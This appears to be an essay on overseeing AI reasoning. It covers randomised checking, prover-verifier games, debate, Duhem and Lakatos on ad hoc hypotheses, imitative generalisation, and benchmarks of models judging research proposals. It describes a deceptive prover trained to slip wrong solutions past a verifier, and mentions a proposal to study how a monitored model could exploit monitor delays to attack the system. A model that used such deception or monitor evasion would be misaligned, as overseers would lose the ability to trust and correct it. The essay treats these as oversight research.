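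The method works much better when every check tests the whole claim. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the column. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Under the assumed rates of human reliability, five such tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. If the person instead spends the same total effort multiplying the matrices in full, the upper bound on the risk of accepting a wrong product is 6.2%, because a long calculation is easier to get wrong. No experiment with people has confirmed these assumptions.

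The second condition is hardest to meet for steps that introduce new constructions. If a lemma comes with a complete proof, checking a randomly chosen step has at least some known chance of exposing an error. If the model simply asserts the lemma, or defines a concept that is supposed to capture an informal idea, there is no complete list of requirements to choose from. The person can ask sensible questions, but nobody can say how likely those questions are to reveal a mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems give no way to work this out for free-form dialogue.

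They also ran simulations in which a second model replaced the person. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. The answers Haiku accepted without revision were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision and only 25% of its right ones. Haiku did not follow the prescribed checks or the threshold in either case, so the results are little evidence for or against the theorem. But they suggest that a judge's acceptance can stop being informative when the subject is too hard for the judge.

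### Training a model to convince a weaker verifier

Another approach is to train the strong model to write arguments that a weaker one can check. In a prover-verifier game, a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates as likely correct, and a deceptive prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that get the same rating. The verifier then trains again on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

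Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training, and the prover was much more accurate. The deceptive prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

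*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that legibility lowered accuracy, with the helpful prover solving about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on answers. To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee train a solver only to be correct, then have a separate translator rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. In their experiment, which used much smaller models, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover in an ordinary game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

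A more theoretical objection concerns the form of Kirchner and colleagues' game, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier gives a verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that optimal play in such a game does not always produce a reliable way of checking, even when one exists. They propose games in which the verifier can ask several questions, which in theory lets it check much harder problems. Questions would be especially useful for an unfamiliar lemma, because the verifier could ask for an example or a proof before rejecting the lemma.

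### Could this training discourage good ideas?

A prover that has to convince a weak verifier may learn to avoid sound arguments that the verifier doesn't recognise. The scoring rule that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues makes this plausible, because it gives −1 to any solution that the verifier rates below the batch average, even if the solution is correct. Kim and Lee's translator faces a similar penalty.

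A model could determine whether dominoes can cover a grid missing two opposite corners either by a long search through cases or by a short argument that colours the squares black and white. If the verifier has seldom seen such colourings and rates the short argument below average, training will make the model produce that argument less often, even though it is correct and easier for a person to follow.

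Training a prover against a weaker verifier could also encourage new constructions. The verifier learns from solutions with known answers, so it may come to recognise a new construction that keeps leading to correct results. A good lemma can also make an argument shorter and easier to check. The effect probably depends a lot on how much weaker the verifier is. Kirchner and colleagues found that when the verifier used about 1/10,000 of the prover's training compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility.

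Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee measured whether training makes sound but unfamiliar constructions less common, and there may be no published measurement. School mathematics is poorly suited to measuring this because its solutions usually introduce no more than a name or an equation for an unknown quantity. A direct test would use problems with two known correct solutions, one familiar and one that relies on an unusual construction, and count how often the model chooses each before and after training.

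Kim and Lee's division of labour between solver and translator might protect unusual ideas, because the solver's own argument doesn't have to satisfy the verifier. But they count a translation as faithful as long as the final answer stays the same, so the translator could drop the solver's construction, write a different argument, and still be scored as perfectly faithful.

These experiments varied the judges, the debaters, the rules or the subject, but none controlled whether the decisive step was direct or introduced a new construction. The comparison between puzzles and programs can't isolate the effect of this difference either, because no judge in that study worked on both. A judge's improvement could therefore come entirely from catching mistakes in direct steps.

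## Can new hypotheses be overseen where no proof is possible?

In a proof, the author must prove, discharge or openly declare every extra hypothesis. Scientists can declare their hypotheses, but they usually can't prove them. An astronomer who explains a planet's odd movements by a second, unseen planet cannot derive that planet's existence from the laws of physics. Discharging the hypothesis would leave only the claim that the unseen planet would explain the movements if it existed, when the astronomer wants to claim that it does exist. An AI system that offers a reason why a drug trial failed, or why a safety test gave a strange result, is in the same position. The overseer has to judge the hypothesis by evidence, which usually bears on several assumptions at once.

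### Which assumption is wrong?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A hypothesis H yields a prediction O only with the help of other assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, logic allows only this inference:

From (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O and not O, infer not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ).

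At least one assumption is false, but it could be any of them. One of Duhem's examples is Isaac Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850, Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many physicists concluded that light was not made of particles. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about the forces between the particles and the water, so a physicist could have kept the particle theory and changed those assumptions.

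This resembles an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that some claim is false but neither knows which. Scientists can often narrow the possibilities by testing a suspect assumption separately, for instance by repeating a measurement with a different instrument. But each test relies on its own assumptions. Duhem concluded that physicists cannot decide by logic alone when to abandon a hypothesis and must rely on "good sense", which differs from person to person. An AI system can therefore always defend a hypothesis by blaming another assumption, without making a logical mistake.

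### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers could blame old observations, Newton's law of gravity, or the assumption that they knew of every large body nearby. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently dropped that assumption and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the deviation. Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, less than one degree from the predicted position. But Le Verrier had overestimated the planet's mass, by a factor of about two, and its average distance from the Sun, which he put at 36 times the Earth's instead of 30.

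In 1859, Le Verrier turned to Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun slowly moves round with each orbit. The pull of the known planets could not account for about 38 arcseconds of this movement per century (the modern figure is 43). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Le Verrier suggested that one or more unseen bodies were circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and announced a new planet, which became known as Vulcan.

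Nobody could confirm that Vulcan existed. Astronomers watched the Sun in March 1877, when Le Verrier had calculated that Vulcan might cross it, and saw nothing. Two observers reported the planet during an eclipse in 1878, but later searches failed. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without another planet, so this time the false assumption was Newton's law of gravity.

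A careful reviewer in 1860 could hardly have known that Vulcan did not exist. The argument for it had the same form and author as the argument for Neptune, and an observer had apparently seen the planet. If anything, the case for Vulcan was stronger, because the method had already worked once. Astronomers had to search the sky for Vulcan to find out that the two cases differed.

### When a hypothesis is ad hoc

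The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such additions in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). Scientists protect the central claims of a research programme, such as Newton's laws, by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around them. Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as each adjustment predicts something new and observation confirms at least some of the new predictions. He used the term "ad hoc" in three senses: for adjustments that predict nothing new, for those whose new predictions all lack confirmation, and for those that merely patch a theory without following from the programme's general approach.

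Four ways of dealing with Mercury show how the standard works:

| Proposal | New prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury's orbit simply turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century | None | Nothing to test |
| Vulcan exists | A planet near the Sun, which sometimes crosses its face | Searches found no planet |
| Gravity weakens with the distance to the power 2.00000016, not 2 (Asaph Hall, 1894) | Small extra shifts in other orbits | The Moon's orbit did not fit |
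| General relativity | The Sun bends passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds | Astronomers observed the bending in 1919 |

General relativity replaced the central claim instead of protecting it. Only the first proposal was ad hoc from the start. The Vulcan hypothesis made new predictions, as the Neptune hypothesis had, and became ad hoc in Lakatos's terms only because those predictions failed. An overseer can therefore reject some hypotheses as soon as an AI proposes them, by asking what else they predict, but has to wait for the others to be tested.

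Waiting for evidence to settle a new hypothesis can go on indefinitely. Lakatos imagined a physicist who explains a planet's deviation from its predicted orbit by a second planet, too small for existing telescopes to detect. When a larger telescope finds nothing, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust hides the second planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Every step makes a testable prediction, so no single step is obviously unreasonable. Lakatos also held that a failing programme may recover, and set no deadline for it. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a deadline is of no practical use to scientists. I think an overseer can partly meet this objection by having the AI state in advance which result would make it withdraw the hypothesis and how many repairs it may make.

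It also matters whether the evidence counts as new. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when Einstein explained it. Elie Zahar, who developed Lakatos's account, argued in 1973 that a known fact can still support a theory if nobody used that fact to construct it. It is hard to show that an AI system didn't use a known fact when it has trained on much of the scientific literature. The safest test uses observations that were made after the AI proposed its hypothesis or were withheld from the AI.

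### Imitative generalisation

Sometimes an overseer needs to judge a hypothesis before any such test is possible. Paul Christiano proposed a method for this in *Learning the prior* (2020), and Barnes developed it in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). The method addresses the risk that a model learns to answer questions whose answers people know, then goes wrong on different questions whose answers they don't know. The known answers may fit several rules equally well, and ordinary training gives people little say over which one the model learns.

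In imitative generalisation, the AI searches for an explicit hypothesis, and people decide how believable it is:

1. The AI proposes a hypothesis z, written so that people can use it.
2. People judge how plausible z is before they see the data. This is its prior probability.
3. People use z to predict each known answer. The probability they give to the actual answers is the likelihood.
4. The AI looks for the z with the highest combined score.
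5. People use that z to answer some of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

Models trained to predict people's judgements would make most of them, since the search may cover a vast number of hypotheses. If xᵢ are the questions with known answers yᵢ, the AI looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term is the log prior and the sum is the log likelihood.

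Here is a small example, adapted from one that Barnes uses. We have 100 labelled photographs of dogs. All the huskies are standing on snow and all the other dogs on grass. The new photographs include huskies on grass. One hypothesis is that huskies are the dogs that look like wolves, and the other is that any dog on snow is a husky. Suppose that people find the first far more plausible, but that the second is easier to apply:

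| | "Huskies look like wolves" | "Dogs on snow are huskies" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability | 10% | 0.001% |
| Log prior | −2.3 | −11.5 |
| Probability given to each correct label | 95% | 99% |
| Log likelihood of 100 labels | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | −7.4 | −12.5 |

On likelihood alone, the snow rule wins. Adding the prior reverses the result, so people would label the new photographs by the dogs' appearance.

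The prior does not keep the wolf rule ahead indefinitely. With 300 photographs of the same kind, the wolf rule totals −17.7 and the snow rule −14.5, so the snow rule wins. More data from the same source will eventually outweigh any fixed prior if the wrong hypothesis fits slightly better. But if one of the 300 photographs shows a husky on grass, the snow rule drops to −19.1 and loses again. One well-chosen observation can affect the result more than hundreds of similar ones, much as Lakatos's emphasis on new predictions would suggest.

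### Hypotheses too large to read, and priors that mislead

A rule about huskies fits into a sentence, but most of what a capable model knows is too long for that. For translating an unfamiliar language, the hypothesis z would have to contain something like a dictionary and a grammar, and for scientific questions it might be far longer. Nobody could read it all, let alone judge how plausible it is. Christiano suggested that people could explore such a hypothesis in pieces with help from AI systems, using debate or a similar method. Their judgement of its plausibility would then be subject to that method's weaknesses. For example, two passages might each look reasonable but together imply something absurd, and both debaters might miss it.

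People's priors can also be wrong. Suppose an astronomer in 1860 had given Vulcan a 50% chance and a new law of gravity a 0.1% chance, and that both explained Mercury's orbit equally well. Vulcan would have scored 500 times higher. If each search had an 80% chance of finding Vulcan if it existed, the new law would have moved ahead only after four failed searches. This also assumes that somebody had already listed the new law as a hypothesis and that the astronomer could understand it well enough to give it a prior.

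Searching through many hypotheses makes misjudgements more dangerous. If people badly overrate only one hypothesis in a million, an AI that searches a billion will find about a thousand of them, and the scoring rule favours them. Some might be honest mistakes that happen to sound right. Others might be persuasive for reasons unrelated to truth, such as flattering the reader's existing views.

### Can models judge research proposals?

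Any method of this kind needs judges who can tell promising ideas from poor ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this for proposals in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One proposal was to study whether a model running inside a monitoring system can observe things that outside testers would miss and that help it attack the system, such as delays in the monitor's responses.

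Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that, after discussion, one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The models had to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred.

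The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The estimate for experienced researchers is 77%. Baig and colleagues calculated it by taking a score for each proposal from another researcher, who had not discussed the proposal with the first researcher, and checking how often the higher score matched the first researcher's choice. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals.

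Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues report that both scored near chance on TASTE. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to the models focusing on how well a proposal answered the original question, which the instructions told them not to do. The models often did this when both proposals answered the same question, and hiding the question improved their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, so part of its poor overall score comes from misapplied criteria and may be fairly easy to correct.

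A single expert who reads an unfamiliar proposal once may be a much less reliable overseer than the 77% human figure suggests. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on pairs of proposals that answered the same question. Discussion did not raise agreement in general, but agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence. The benchmark therefore consists of unusually clear cases, and the models had to judge them without discussion.

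In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% came from different views of a proposal's importance, novelty or feasibility, and 17% arose because one researcher had misread the text. The disagreements about facts are a problem for imitative generalisation, which needs a prior. If experienced researchers have different priors, the winning hypothesis may depend on which researcher supplies the prior.

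TASTE gives an overseer good reason not to let models like these choose between new safety ideas on their own. But it doesn't show that the models were wrong about which research would succeed, because nobody carried out the proposals. A model would lose points for pointing out a real flaw that the researchers had missed. The benchmark also doesn't separate proposals that introduce a new concept from those that apply a known method to a new case.

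*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure, too, can penalise originality, since a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

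Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them plan experiments, see the results and plan again, while a separate program wrote the code. To reach the same score, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power for experiments as the best human expert, although the margin of error is wide. The problems were fixed in advance and each had a measurable score, so the models' mistaken hypotheses wasted only some computing time. A hypothesis about how future AI systems will behave cannot be scored this way until those systems exist.
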